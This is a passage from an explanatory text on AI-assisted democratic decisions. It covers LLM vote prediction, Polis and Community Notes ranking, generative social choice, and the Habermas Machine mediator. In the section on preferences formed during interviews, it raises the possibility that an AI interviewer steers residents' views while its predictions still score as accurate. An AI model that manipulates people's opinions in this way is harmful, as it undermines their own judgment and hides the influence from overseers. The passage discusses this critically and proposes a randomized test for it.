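To check whether the language models had merely learned that left-wing voters like Lula's proposals, the researchers compared the models with a rule that always picks the proposal of the candidate closest to the voter's ideology. The models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons. They were also right 65% to 77% of the time when both proposals came from the same candidate, where the rule makes no prediction.

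The predictions helped even more with estimating the group's overall preferences. The researchers calculated each proposal's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won, and checked how well a small sample reproduced the win rates among all 267 people. The choices of a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, accounted for about 30% of the variation in these win rates. Adding predicted choices for some of the other participants raised that to about 75%. When the sample was a quarter of the participants, adding predictions gained only 7 to 10 percentage points.

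Long ballots are much harder to predict. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) simulated 363 elections by rerunning a few real votes with AI voters, using different models, ballot formats and voting rules. For three US presidential elections, the models' choices matched people's 84.5% of the time, but the descriptions of the voters included their party and ideology, which made matching easier. The match was 28% in a survey with five hypothetical projects, held before Aarau's 2023 budget vote, and 5.7% in the vote itself, which had 33 projects. Random guessing on a single-choice ballot would match 50%, 20% and 3% of the time, respectively.

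The winning projects chosen by AI and human voters matched far better than their ballots did. In Aarau, the AI and human results agreed by 69.9% on average under the method of equal shares and another proportional rule, well above the figure for the usual rule of funding the most popular projects. Equal shares funds many cheap projects that need little support, and these tend to win whoever votes, so the agreement doesn't show that the models understood the electorate. When the researchers removed 80% of the human voters without replacing them, 84% of the winners stayed the same.

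The study's most hopeful finding is about people who don't vote. The researchers took 252 Aarau voters and identified those whose survey answers suggested low engagement, weak digital skills or distrust of institutions. They deleted these people's ballots, measured how far the result moved, and added AI ballots in their place. Under equal shares, AI ballots for three-quarters of the 126 least engaged voters recovered up to 50% more of the lost agreement than AI ballots for randomly chosen voters did. But these "abstainers" had all voted and answered two surveys, and the models were given their stated views on types of project. A town has no such information about residents who don't answer its letters, and those residents may also want different things from the people who voted.

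An AI agent can also learn what a person wants from an interview instead of a list of traits. In *Training AI to Govern for Us*, Hall, Fleming and Mayhew describe a Stanford class in which thirty students first voted on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that their answers would later serve as a test. Each student then trained a personal AI agent in conversation, and the system added a record of the student's answers to the agent's instructions. On average, the agents matched their students on 62% of the votes, against 50% for a coin toss. A coin toss is a weak baseline, since an agent that always copied the class majority would also beat it unless the class was evenly split on every proposal.

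Two of the thirty agents matched their students on all ten votes. If every agent had a 62% chance of matching each vote, two or more perfect scores would occur only about 3% of the time, so some interviews probably worked better than others. One of the two students noticed after about twenty questions that her agent kept returning to topics she had already covered, and asked it for ten questions she would find really hard. The other told his agent to argue with his answers. Two successes are too few to show that these techniques work in general.

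The models in all three tests were small or are now old, and newer ones may well predict better. But even a better model can't distinguish two people with the same description, so accuracy also depends on how much each person is willing to reveal.

### When errors cancel and when they add up

Suppose 55% of the town's residents want the bypass and 45% don't, and a model predicts each vote with 62% accuracy, whichever side the resident is on. The model correctly counts 62% of the supporters, or 34.1% of the town, and wrongly adds 38% of the opponents, or 17.1%. Predicted support is therefore 51.2%, a lead of 2.4 points when the actual lead is ten.

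Chance can reverse such a small lead when there are few voters, but independent errors increasingly cancel as the number of voters grows. If the predictions have accuracy *a* and the winner's predicted vote share exceeds one half by *d* (here 0.012), 95% confidence in the right winner requires about *a*(1 − *a*)(1.645/*d*)² voters.

| Accuracy | Predicted support | Voters needed | Shared bias that reverses the result |
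|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 51.2% | about 4,400 | more than 1.2 points |
| 76.7% | 52.7% | about 680 | more than 2.7 points |
| 90% | 54.0% | about 150 | more than 4 points |

The town has 20,000 adults, so independent errors would do little harm even at 62%. But if a shared bias makes the model underestimate support for the bypass by two points, predicted support is 49.2% and the bypass loses. With a million voters, the wrong result would be even more certain.

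The usual accuracy figure can hide such a bias. If the model correctly predicts 60% of supporters and 65% of opponents, its overall accuracy is still 62%, but its estimate of support is 48.75%. Such differences are realistic, since all six models in the Brazilian experiment were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for college graduates than for everyone else.

Even the most accurate possible predictions of what each person wants can add up to the wrong total. Suppose a town has three neighborhoods of equal size, two with 55% support for the bypass and one with 10%, so overall support is 40%. A model that has only people's addresses will be right most often if it predicts "yes" for everyone in the first two neighborhoods and "no" for everyone in the third. Its predictions are correct for two-thirds of residents, but they add up to a two-thirds majority for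 the bypass, which most residents oppose. The town could avoid this error by adding up each resident's probability of support instead, provided the probabilities are accurate.

With more than two options, the voting rule matters as well. Kahng and colleagues assumed that a model often swaps options that are next to each other in a person's true ranking and rarely swaps distant ones. They proved that under the Borda count, if two options' true scores are far enough apart, the chance that prediction errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as voters are added. All rules that follow the pairwise majorities whenever these form no cycle, including the Schulze method and Kemeny's rule, lack this protection.

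For example, 100 voters rank ten options. 55 of them put A first and B second, and the other 45 put B first and A last, so A beats B by 55 to 45. If the model swaps neighboring options 20% of the time and almost never swaps distant ones, A loses 11 of its 55 votes and gains none, so B wins by 56 to 44. The errors are independent, but they don't cancel, because only A's supporters rank A and B next to each other. Under the Borda count, B leads by 845 points to 495 before any errors, so the errors hardly matter.

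This result conflicts with the previous section's advice, which favored the Schulze method as safer because copies of an option can't change the winner. A town that let AI both write the options and predict the votes would face both problems. The Habermas Machine, the AI mediator introduced earlier, applies the Schulze method to predicted rankings, but Revel and Pénigaud note in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025) that participants then rank the four leading statements themselves.

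The guarantee for the Borda count also assumes that errors about one voter are unrelated to errors about another. This is unlikely when all the predictions come from one model with the same training data and instructions. If the errors for any two residents have a correlation of even 0.01, then 20,000 predictions are about as informative as 100 independent ones, and at 62% accuracy the right side wins only about 60% of the time. A change in the model's instructions could also change thousands of votes at once.

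Using several models may help less than one would hope. The Brazilian researchers took the majority prediction of their language models, and Gudiño-Rosero reports that it did no better than single models. One would expect this if the models tend to be wrong about the same people.

A better safeguard is to ask a random sample of residents directly and use their answers to correct the predictions. But most of the information then comes from the sample. In the 55–45 example, even with the best weighting, predictions that are 62% accurate add about as much information as 6% more respondents would, and predictions that are 76.7% accurate add about as much as 40% more. For a single question like the bypass, the town might as well hold a poll or a vote. Predictions are more useful when there are hundreds of decisions and few people have answered questions about any one of them, as with the food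 donations.

### Preferences that form during the interview

All these calculations assume that each resident has a true preference, which a prediction either matches or misses. Revel and Pénigaud object that people often have no informed opinion ready, and that what they report depends on how and when someone asks. They describe methods that arrange opinions in a "will matrix", with a row for each person and a column for each proposal, and predict the missing cells. Many of those cells are for proposals the person has never considered. There is also no collective will independent of any procedure against which to check the result. Revel and Pénigaud therefore accept such systems for helping people explore what they think, but not for making binding decisions.

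The food project offers some support for this view. One volunteer favored small organizations in some answers and large ones in others, but when she wrote a scoring rule, she decided that size shouldn't matter at all. Her first answers helped her make up her mind, and a model fitted to them would have given weight to a feature she later rejected. Hall and colleagues saw something similar at Stanford, where participants were often unsure what they thought. Sometimes the AI put into words a principle they recognized as their own, and at other times it felt as if they were letting it think for them.

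Defenders of prediction can reply that a good interview helps people form the preferences it records. A fixed questionnaire has the same questions for everyone, while an AI interviewer can look for contradictions and ask further questions about hard cases, as the two most successful students made theirs do. Revel and Pénigaud propose similar systems, called AI Reflectors, which take open-ended answers, encourage people to reconsider them, and summarize where the group agrees and where it can't agree. DemNext's *Deliberative Muscles & AI* similarly distinguishes between chatbots that infer a person's position from demographic data and prompts that help people work out their own values.

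This is a good reply to the claim that elicitation must distort what people want, since people also form their views by talking to friends and neighbors. It is weaker as a defense of binding decisions, because an interviewer that helps people think can also steer them, and we can't tell from accuracy scores which has happened. If an AI talks a resident into supporting the bypass and then predicts a "yes", the prediction will be correct. The Stanford test avoided this problem because students voted before the interviews, but an agent was therefore marked wrong if its student had changed their mind for good reasons.

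A town could test whether AI interviewers steer residents' opinions by randomly assigning residents to interviewers with different models or instructions, then asking for their views again a few weeks later. If the groups clearly differed in their opinions, the choice of interviewer would partly determine the vote.

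## Selecting statements that represent a large crowd

Interviews and other consultations that let people answer in their own words produce text. If the town invites proposals for the bypass, it may receive thousands, but the council has time to study perhaps ten. The town therefore needs a rule for choosing which ones the council studies.

Suppose 1,000 residents take part, 900 from across the town and 100 from beside the planned route. Statement X is "Build the bypass as soon as possible", and 95% of the larger group agree with it, but only 10% of the smaller group do. Statement Y is "Build the bypass, but with noise barriers and no trucks at night", and 70% of each group agree with it.

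| Rule | Statement X | Statement Y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall support | 86.5% | 70% | X |
| Support in one group times support in the other | 0.095 | 0.49 | Y |
| Ten statements, shared out by group size | | | One of the ten goes to the smaller group, if its members share a view |

Ranking statements by overall support identifies what most people want, which here is a plan that few of the people beside the road accept. Ranking them by the product identifies what both groups can accept. A proportional slate is a short list of statements that gives each group space in line with its size. It shows the council which views exist and how common they are, rather than where people agree.

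### How Polis works

Polis is an open-source consultation platform that dates from 2012 and became known through its use in Taiwan. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analyzed the records of 119 Polis conversations. They work like this:

1. The organizer writes some opening statements, typically about 23.
2. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can't reply to a statement, but they can add their own in up to 140 characters. The organizer can reject these, and organizers rejected about 45% of them.
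3. Software puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It fills the empty cells with the statement's average vote and compresses the table into a flat map on which people who vote alike are close together.
4. A clustering algorithm divides the people on the map into two to five groups.
5. For each statement, the software estimates what share of each group agrees and multiplies the shares.

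The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula for the last step. If a group has cast V votes on a statement and A of them are "agree", the group's estimated agreement is (A + 1)/(V + 2). The added numbers put the estimate at one half when nobody has voted and keep it above zero. If all 1,000 residents vote, X scores about 0.10 and Y about 0.49.

Multiplying the clusters' acceptance rates gives even a small group something close to a veto. Suppose the software finds a cluster of 20 people who all reject a statement that 95% of the other 980 accept. That statement scores 0.04, while one that half of each cluster accepts scores 0.25. This is useful for finding common ground, but if a town made decisions this way, 20 people could block what 93% of residents want.

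In 2018, Aufstehen, a left-wing German movement, used Polis to ask its early supporters what it should stand for. This was the largest conversation in Gelauff's collection, with 33,547 participants and over 2 million votes, or about 60 per participant. The median conversation had 332 participants. Aufstehen received 26% of the responses in the first 24 hours. No meeting could have collected so many opinions so quickly, but they came from supporters who chose to take part, so they are weak evidence of what the German public thought.

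When participants can keep adding statements, few people see them all. In such conversations, the median participant voted on 15% of the statements available. The software therefore chooses which statements to show each person, favoring those that are new, that separate the groups or that people tend to agree with. After ten votes, a statement that everyone agreed with gets 121 times the weight of an equally divisive one that everyone disagreed with. A good idea can disappear because its first few readers passed on it. From March 2025 to July 2026, a bug gave all statements the same weight, so organizers were not running the intended procedure. Gelauff could trace the bug because the code is public.

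### How the result depends on the clusters

Y had the higher product because the two clusters matched the division between the town and the people beside the route. Suppose instead that most of the statements were about parking, and that people's opinions on parking had nothing to do with where they live. The software might then put half of each group in each cluster. X would have 86.5% support in both clusters and a product of 0.75, while Y's product would still be 0.49, so X would win even though the votes on X and Y were the same.

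The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, acknowledges that Polis's scores can vary significantly with the groups. In Gelauff's data, the groups do not appear very stable. The software updates them as votes arrive, starting from the previous result each time, so the final groups depend partly on the order of events. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, their number matched the reported one in 70 of 112 conversations. The recalculated number was higher in 33 and lower in 9. Neither number is necessarily right, but reports and news stories often lead with the number of groups as if it were a fact about the public.

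The software also always divides people into at least two groups, even in a town that largely agrees. It reported exactly two in about three-quarters of the conversations, so a small minority is unlikely to get its own group. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, notes that the clustering method minimizes the total distance between people and the centers of their groups, which can leave some people far from their own group's center. If the town had two large camps, the method might split the 100 people beside the route between those camps, and the product would no longer protect them.

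Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) found in *The Structure of Bridging* that, with the total number of supporters fixed, the product is highest when equal numbers come from each group, however much the groups differ in size. Suppose everyone beside the route and half of the larger group agree with statement Z, "Build the bypass in a tunnel". It scores 0.50 and beats Y, even though only 55% of residents support Z and 70% support Y. Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations used for peacebuilding in Libya, avoids this by scoring each statement by its lowest level of support in any group, which is 70% for Y and 50% for Z. Its organizers usually define the groups in advance, which removes the uncertainty about clusters but lets them decide which divisions count.

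Blair and colleagues propose replacing a single set of groups with many divisions, one for each statement, between the people who approve of it and those who don't. Their method measures how well every other statement connects the two sides of each division, and a statement's final score is its average over all these divisions. In one version, the score is equivalent to adding up how often each pair of people who approve of the statement disagree about everything else. In tests on French election ballots and Polis data, the method's rankings were much less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's rankings.

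This looks like an improvement, but it brings back a problem from voting rules. Because every statement counts equally in the average, fifty rewordings of one statement about parking would make the division over parking count fifty times. A town using the method would first have to merge near-copies, and someone would have to decide which statements to merge.

### The model behind Community Notes

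Community Notes, a feature of the social network X (formerly Twitter), adds context to misleading posts. Contributors write notes and rate each other's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Software then decides which notes everyone sees. It places each rater and each note on a scale of viewpoints that it learns from the ratings, rather than using fixed groups.

Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives the current formula for the main model:

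predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the overall average, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint and fₙ is the note's slant. If fᵤ and fₙ have the same sign, the rater tends to like the note because it suits their side. The note's general helpfulness, iₙ, is the part of its appeal that neither generosity nor viewpoint explains. The software fits these numbers to all the ratings, with penalties for large values. To appear publicly, a note must have an iₙ of at least 0.40, have a slant between −0.5 and 0.5, and pass some further checks.

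In the bypass example, suppose raters' usual rating is 0.3 and the two groups have viewpoints of +1 and −1. Ignoring the penalties, statement X gets a helpfulness of 0.225 and a slant of 0.425, because 0.3 + 0.225 + 0.425 = 0.95 for the larger group and 0.3 + 0.225 − 0.425 = 0.10 for the smaller one. Statement Y gets a helpfulness of 0.40 and no slant, so it just qualifies and X doesn't.

But the ratings alone don't determine where zero is on the scale of viewpoints. If the larger group is at +0.2 and the smaller one at −1.8, all the predicted ratings stay the same, but the helpfulness of statement X rises to 0.565. X then qualifies with a higher score than Y, so the ranking is the same as under overall support. The model's penalties determine where zero is, and the penalty on raters' viewpoints pulls it toward the average rater. Other penalties may pull it the other way, but the model could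 protect a minority less if most raters are on one side.

The penalties also make the threshold depend on how many people have rated a note. They have about the same effect as starting each note with nine ratings of zero helpfulness. If a note's ratings are on average 0.5 above what the model expects from those raters, it needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40, and if they are 0.6 above, it needs 18. This prevents a few enthusiastic friends from getting a note published, but it also holds back good notes on posts that few raters see. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met the model's other conditions and estimated that about a third had high enough ratings but too few of them.

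A "helpful" rating can count against a note. Few people would accept an election with the same property, in which an extra vote for a candidate could make that candidate lose. For example, if the model predicts 0.7 from a generous rater who then gives a 1, the rating is only 0.3 above the prediction, so it lowers the average and can push a borderline note below 0.40.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its evidence is at least as strong as that for several already published notes, on eight measures of support and opposition from the two sides. If the model's estimates of the raters are held fixed, a rating higher than the rater usually gives can't make a note lose its published status under this rule. In a replay of 857,256 notes, the rule published 75.4% of the notes that the platform had published, a median of 0.9 hours earlier, and added 35,945 others. Later raters found the added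 notes about as helpful as those that only the existing system published.

### What Community Notes achieves

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which reposts of a misleading post fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another that found a 62% reduction in spread. It also cites a check of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes, but other researchers did these studies.

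However, the notes usually come late. Laprevotte reports that only 9% of proposed notes appear publicly, on average 26 hours after the post, and that notes have historically become visible after about 80% of a post's engagement has already happened. If reposts follow the same pattern, cutting the remaining fifth by 46% prevents about 9% of all reposts. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found a median wait of 15.3 hours for a post's first helpful note, so the typical wait is somewhat shorter than the average suggests.

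Coverage also differs by language. Among languages with more than 1,000 notes, the share that raters found helpful ranged from 5.83% in Polish to 24.26% in Serbian, according to *Community Notes* (2025). *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the overall share had been broadly declining since May 2024. The paper plausibly argues that this matters because most authors see most of their notes fail to be rated helpful, and may stop writing.

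Many notes are bad or unnecessary, so a low publication rate isn't necessarily a fault. But a rule that requires agreement between sides will not publish notes on questions that divide them, even when one side is right. The model measures whether people who usually disagree both find a note helpful, and accuracy affects the result only because raters on both sides care about it.

### Notes written by AI

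*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed that both people and language models should write notes, while only people rate them. Community Notes admitted its first AI writer in September 2025. Anyone can build an AI writer, but it must pass quality checks, and its daily limit depends on how raters judge its notes. It may write 50 notes a day if the share that succeed exceeds the share that fail by 10 percentage points, and 500 a day if the difference is 20 points.

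Miller and colleagues report that the number of helpful notes per day had risen by 86% by September 2026. Most of the AI notes come from the Community Writer, which the company behind Community Notes built. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that appeared publicly, while using only 22% of raters' ratings.

The system is efficient partly because it predicts people's judgments before asking for them. One model estimates which posts are likely to receive a helpful note, and another, trained on past ratings, rejects drafts that raters probably won't like. A third uses early ratings to decide whether to delete a note, and can do so after as few as three. People still decide what appears, so this is a modest use of predicted preferences. But raters never see the rejected drafts, so a model that underestimates how much they would like some kind of note could keep it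 from the public without anyone noticing.

Miller and colleagues describe AI writing as an addition to human work. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% only from people. They infer that people saw the AI notes on the posts with only AI notes and felt no need to write another. But their figures suggest that AI may also have replaced some human work. For every 100 helpful notes a day before September 2025, all written by people, there were later 186. The Community Writer wrote 52% of those, so everyone else, including other AI systems, wrote about 89. This is a rough estimate, because the increase and the 52% share come from slightly different months, and human contributions might have fallen anyway.

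Ratings have not kept up with the number of notes. From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, submissions grew 1.59 times while ratings per note fell by 35%, according to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), so the total number of ratings grew by only about 3%. AI has made notes easier to write, but the method still depends on volunteers to read them. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, which the platform introduced in February 2026. Grok drafts these notes and contributors improve them through ratings and suggestions, which adds to the same volunteers' work.

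### Generative social choice

Polis and Community Notes choose among texts that already exist, but there may be a better text that nobody has submitted. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write new statements and a proportional rule to choose which ones belong on the slate.

Their method asks the model two kinds of question:

- A discriminative query asks how highly a given person would rate a given statement. The answer is a predicted preference.
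- A generative query gives the model a set of people and a number r, and asks for the statement that the r people who like it best would rate as highly as possible. What counts is the lowest rating among those r people.

With 1,000 residents and a slate of ten statements, each statement should represent 100 people. The algorithm starts with everyone in a pool and searches for the statement that best satisfies a group of 100 of them. It adds this statement to the slate, removes the 100 people who rate it highest and repeats the process with the other 900. After ten rounds, the algorithm has assigned each resident to one statement.

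If the model answers every query perfectly, the slate has a property that Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. With n people and k statements, this means that if a group of at least n/k people all rate some statement at or above a given level, the slate assigns at least one member of the group a statement which that member also rates at or above that level. This holds for any statement that anyone could write, including those the algorithm never considered.

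To prove the property, suppose it fails. Then there are 100 people who would all rate some statement at least 5, but who each received one they rate lower. Consider the round in which the first of them left the pool. All 100 were still there when it began, so the model could have written their statement, which at least 100 people rate 5 or higher. The statement it wrote must have done at least as well, so everyone who left in that round rated it at least 5. That includes the first of the 100 to leave, which contradicts the assumption.

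If the 100 people beside the route hold the same view, the slate is therefore certain to include it. The guarantee is weaker for a group that agrees on one thing and differs on others, because it ends as soon as one member is satisfied. If ten of the neighbors leave the pool early with a general statement about noise, the other 90 are too few to claim a statement, since that takes 100 people.

The generative query is also difficult to run for a large crowd, because the model must read something about everyone in the pool. Fish and colleagues proved that if each query can cover only an eighth of the people, the number of queries needed can grow exponentially. But their worst case requires an unusual population, in which almost any set of people has a statement that appeals to them and nobody else. If opinions have more structure, random samples are enough, and the required sample size is the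 same for 20,000 people as for 20 million. But it grows with roughly the fourth power of the number of statements in the slate, so doubling that number requires samples about 16 times as large.

### A trial on abortion policy

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tested the method on opinions about abortion, using GPT-4o as the language model. They recruited 100 US residents, chosen to match the population by gender and 2020 vote. Each participant answered open questions, summarized their view in three sentences, and rated five example statements on a seven-point scale from "very poorly" to "exceptionally".

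The model predicted ratings fairly well. When the researchers hid one of a participant's ratings, its prediction was off by 0.93 points on average. When two ratings differed, the model put the higher one first 86.7% of the time.

Generating statements was harder because GPT-4o could write a compromise for a given set of people but was poor at finding people who might agree. The researchers used a clustering algorithm to propose sets of people, had GPT-4o write a statement for each set, and kept the statement with the best predicted ratings. Clusters play a smaller part here than in Polis because they only suggest candidates. Bad clusters can still make the slate worse, since the model may never write a statement that a group scattered across clusters would have liked.

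The final slate had three statements in favor of abortion rights and one against. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. This mix broadly fits a Pew poll in which 63% of Americans said abortion should be legal in all or most cases.

A new sample of 100 people then rated the slate of five statements. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the total rating, and 84 of the 100 said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". For comparison, the researchers also gave GPT-4o all the responses and simply asked it for five statements, and that slate satisfied 78 people.

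The advantage of six people is small for a sample of this size. The researchers also tested each slate by looking for groups that would prefer a statement from the other one. The largest such group had five people when they tested the algorithm's slate and nine when they tested the simple one, while a group needed 20 to show that a slate was unfair. On this question, then, most of the benefit came from the language model, and the algorithm added a little. Abortion may be an easy case, because the main positions are well known and appeared often in the model's training data. The algorithm might matter more for a local dispute with an unfamiliar minority view, but the trial didn't test that.

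Some other evidence suggests that proportional methods help. Gelauff cites a randomized trial by Venkat (2024) in which people felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice algorithm than by a Polis summary.

### Imperfect answers and word budgets

The guarantee assumes perfect answers, which no model gives. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) proves a version that allows for errors. Predicted ratings may be off by a limited amount, and generated statements may have somewhat less support than the best possible ones. The guarantee weakens gradually as these errors grow. A group may need to be larger than its fair share, or its preferred statement may need to be better by some margin, before it has a valid complaint. The algorithm doesn't require the size of the errors as an input, but the town needs to know it to judge how much protection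 the guarantee offers.

The sequel also replaces the fixed number of statements with a budget of words. As in the method of equal shares, each person controls an equal part of the budget. If the town allows 200 words, the 900 residents control 180 of them and the 100 people beside the route control 20. Without this rule, a slate with one sentence for each side could make a 9-to-1 split look even, as a news report can when it quotes one supporter and one opponent.

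Boehmer and colleagues built a system called PROSE that takes only people's texts and a word limit as input. On four datasets, taken from drug reviews and a Polis conversation about improving a city, it beat four simpler methods on satisfaction and proportionality. But a model estimated how satisfied people would be, so the test partly checked one set of predictions against another. The abortion trial is better evidence because people themselves rated the statements.

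### Details that summaries lose

Proportional representation can leave a small group with very little space. In Weinberg's example from the first section, 200 of 10,000 comments on a transit plan concerned its effect on one immigrant neighborhood. A slate of ten statements has one for every 1,000 people, so those 200 aren't entitled to any. They would be entitled to one only if the slate had at least 50. In a 500-word report, their share would be ten words. A summary could therefore leave out the neighborhood and still meet the guarantee of proportionality.

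Proportionality is also the wrong standard for some comments. The kidney patient's objection that a new allocation system would penalize healthy habits was important however many people shared it. If only one resident knows that the planned route crosses a well, the council needs to hear about it. All the methods in this section count or predict how many people like a statement, so none of them ensures that a fact reported by only one person is kept. Polis participants can submit such a fact, but the software may show it to few people, and those who don't know whether it's true will probably pass.

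Some of the loss happens before any rule applies. Polis limits statements to 140 characters, which is enough for a position but rarely for the reasons behind it. In the abortion trial, participants wrote between 124 and 1,324 words each. GPT-4o condensed their open answers into bullet points and a short overview, then wrote the statements from those. To find people with similar views, the researchers compared participants on 50 randomly chosen bullet points. An unusual argument could be lost at either step. The proof does not cover this loss because it assumes that the model already has accurate information about everyone's views.

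For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest having participants vote on the slate alongside statements that other participants wrote. The organizers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a group that the slate had unfairly ignored. This check would catch many errors in the model's predictions, but not the missing well or a group too small to be entitled to a statement.

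For those, someone has to read the original comments. A town could publish them, link each statement to the comments behind it, and have a clerk check a random sample for anything the slate leaves out. A clerk who read 150 of the 10,000 transit comments would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one from the immigrant neighborhood. At five minutes each, reading them would take less than two working days. The comment about the well would still have only a 1.5% chance of being in the sample, so the town should also ask a model to list factual claims that appear in only a few comments, and have an engineer check them.

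## AI mediators that draft statements a group can accept

A slate of statements shows a council which views exist, but sometimes a group needs a single text that its members can accept, such as a contract, a party platform or the town's instructions to the engineers who will design the bypass. Human mediators often work toward such a text by meeting each side in private and then proposing wording. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine automates this kind of mediation. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose work shaped the theory of deliberative democracy.

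### How the Habermas Machine works

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure in which a group of about five people considers a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

1. Each participant has five minutes to write an opinion in private. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model takes all the opinions as input and drafts 16 group statements.
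3. A smaller model, called the reward model, scores how much each person would agree with each draft, given what that person wrote. The scores give every participant a predicted ranking of the drafts.
4. The Schulze method, the voting rule that copies of an option can't sway, combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats this simulated election to produce several winning statements.
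5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the Schulze method picks one.
6. Each participant writes a private critique of it. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements, and the participants rank those.
7. The participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

People's rankings therefore decide only among the drafts selected by the reward model's predictions, and nobody sees a draft that the model wrongly ranks low. The system excludes exact repeats but does nothing else to make the 16 drafts differ, so a view missing from all of them can return only through the critiques.

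The researchers split earlier participants' rankings into pairs and trained the reward model on them. If drafts A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the model's probability that a participant prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of two points means 88%. The researchers trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly.

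Neither model checks facts. If all five members of a group wrongly believe that the bypass would cross a nature reserve, their statement will probably repeat the mistake.

### What the experiments found

Between January and August 2023, 5,734 UK residents took part. That total appears to include the 2,473 people whose answers trained the models. Each result below comes from a smaller group.

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. Mediators received instructions and could earn a bonus of up to about half their pay for writing statements that the group preferred. The other members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.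 A separate panel of 155 people found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but found no significant difference in how fairly they summarized the opinions or whether they included the minority view. The AI's advantage was modest and the human mediators were beginners, so a professional might do better than 44%.

The critiques improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time, depending on the cohort. They might have favored it only because they had worked on it, so the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and gave the critiques to only one of two versions of the system. The groups ranked the revisions from that version higher.

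Mediation also left groups less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage-point gap between the two sides of a question, so a group of five split 4 to 1 scores 60 and one split 3 to 2 scores 20. Average agreement rose by about 8 points, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five such groups. In the first cohort, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

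In a control experiment, 372 people rated each other's written opinions instead of group statements, and agreement didn't change. The study's summary calls this a direct exchange of views, but the participants didn't talk to each other. The result suggests that a written compromise does more to bring people into agreement than reading the opinions behind it, but the experiment didn't test whether a good discussion would work as well. Groups converged by a similar amount in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from this kind of mediation rather than from AI.

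The researchers measured the minority's influence by using a language model to place every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". The minority made up 29% of a divided group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. If the majority is at +1 and the minority at −1, the revision moves the statement from +0.42 to +0.28. People's own positions still shifted toward the majority more often than toward the minority. Giving critics extra weight also gives people a reason to exaggerate their criticism, which the section "How AI changes the manipulation of collective decisions" discusses.

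The researchers then repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Only these 200 were representative, although *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes all 5,734 participants that way. They met online for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023, without the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally hear. Agreement within groups rose as before. Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could also check whether opinion moved in the same direction across groups. They found some evidence that it did on five of the questions.

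| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

On asylum and national pride, a minority became a majority, so shifts of this size could reverse a real decision. The researchers tested whether slanted statements had caused the shifts and found no significant link between a group's statements leaning toward "agree" and its members moving that way. The estimated link was positive but too uncertain to rule out some influence. The assembly also had no control group, so some people might have changed their minds just from thinking about the questions for an hour.

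### What the simulated election contributes

Tessler and colleagues also tested versions of the system with parts removed. In their 2026 follow-up, they report that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed. Writing many drafts and choosing well among them helped more than training the drafting model further.

By contrast, in the abortion trial in the previous section, simply asking GPT-4o for five statements satisfied almost as many people as the full algorithm did. The two trials had different aims, but an election may add less when the model writes better drafts. The Habermas Machine's drafts came from a version of Chinchilla, a model from 2022. The researchers also tried prompting a newer model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, without extra training, but it predicted people's rankings less well than the small reward model. This suggests that training on real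 rankings mattered more than size. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now old too, so the comparison might come out differently with a current model.

The election doesn't protect minorities. Under the Schulze method, a draft that more than half the voters rank first always wins, so three like-minded members of a group of five can choose the statement whatever the other two think. The weight of 0.36 is a result from these drafts and these participants, who may have been willing to compromise with the minority, and not a guarantee like the one for proportional slates. A predecessor of the system could instead choose the draft with the highest total predicted approval, or the one with the highest predicted approval from whoever liked it least. Both rules require comparing how strongly different people feel, and someone who exaggerates would gain from them. The operator's choice of rule partly determines how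 much a minority can obtain.

### Newer tests of AI facilitation

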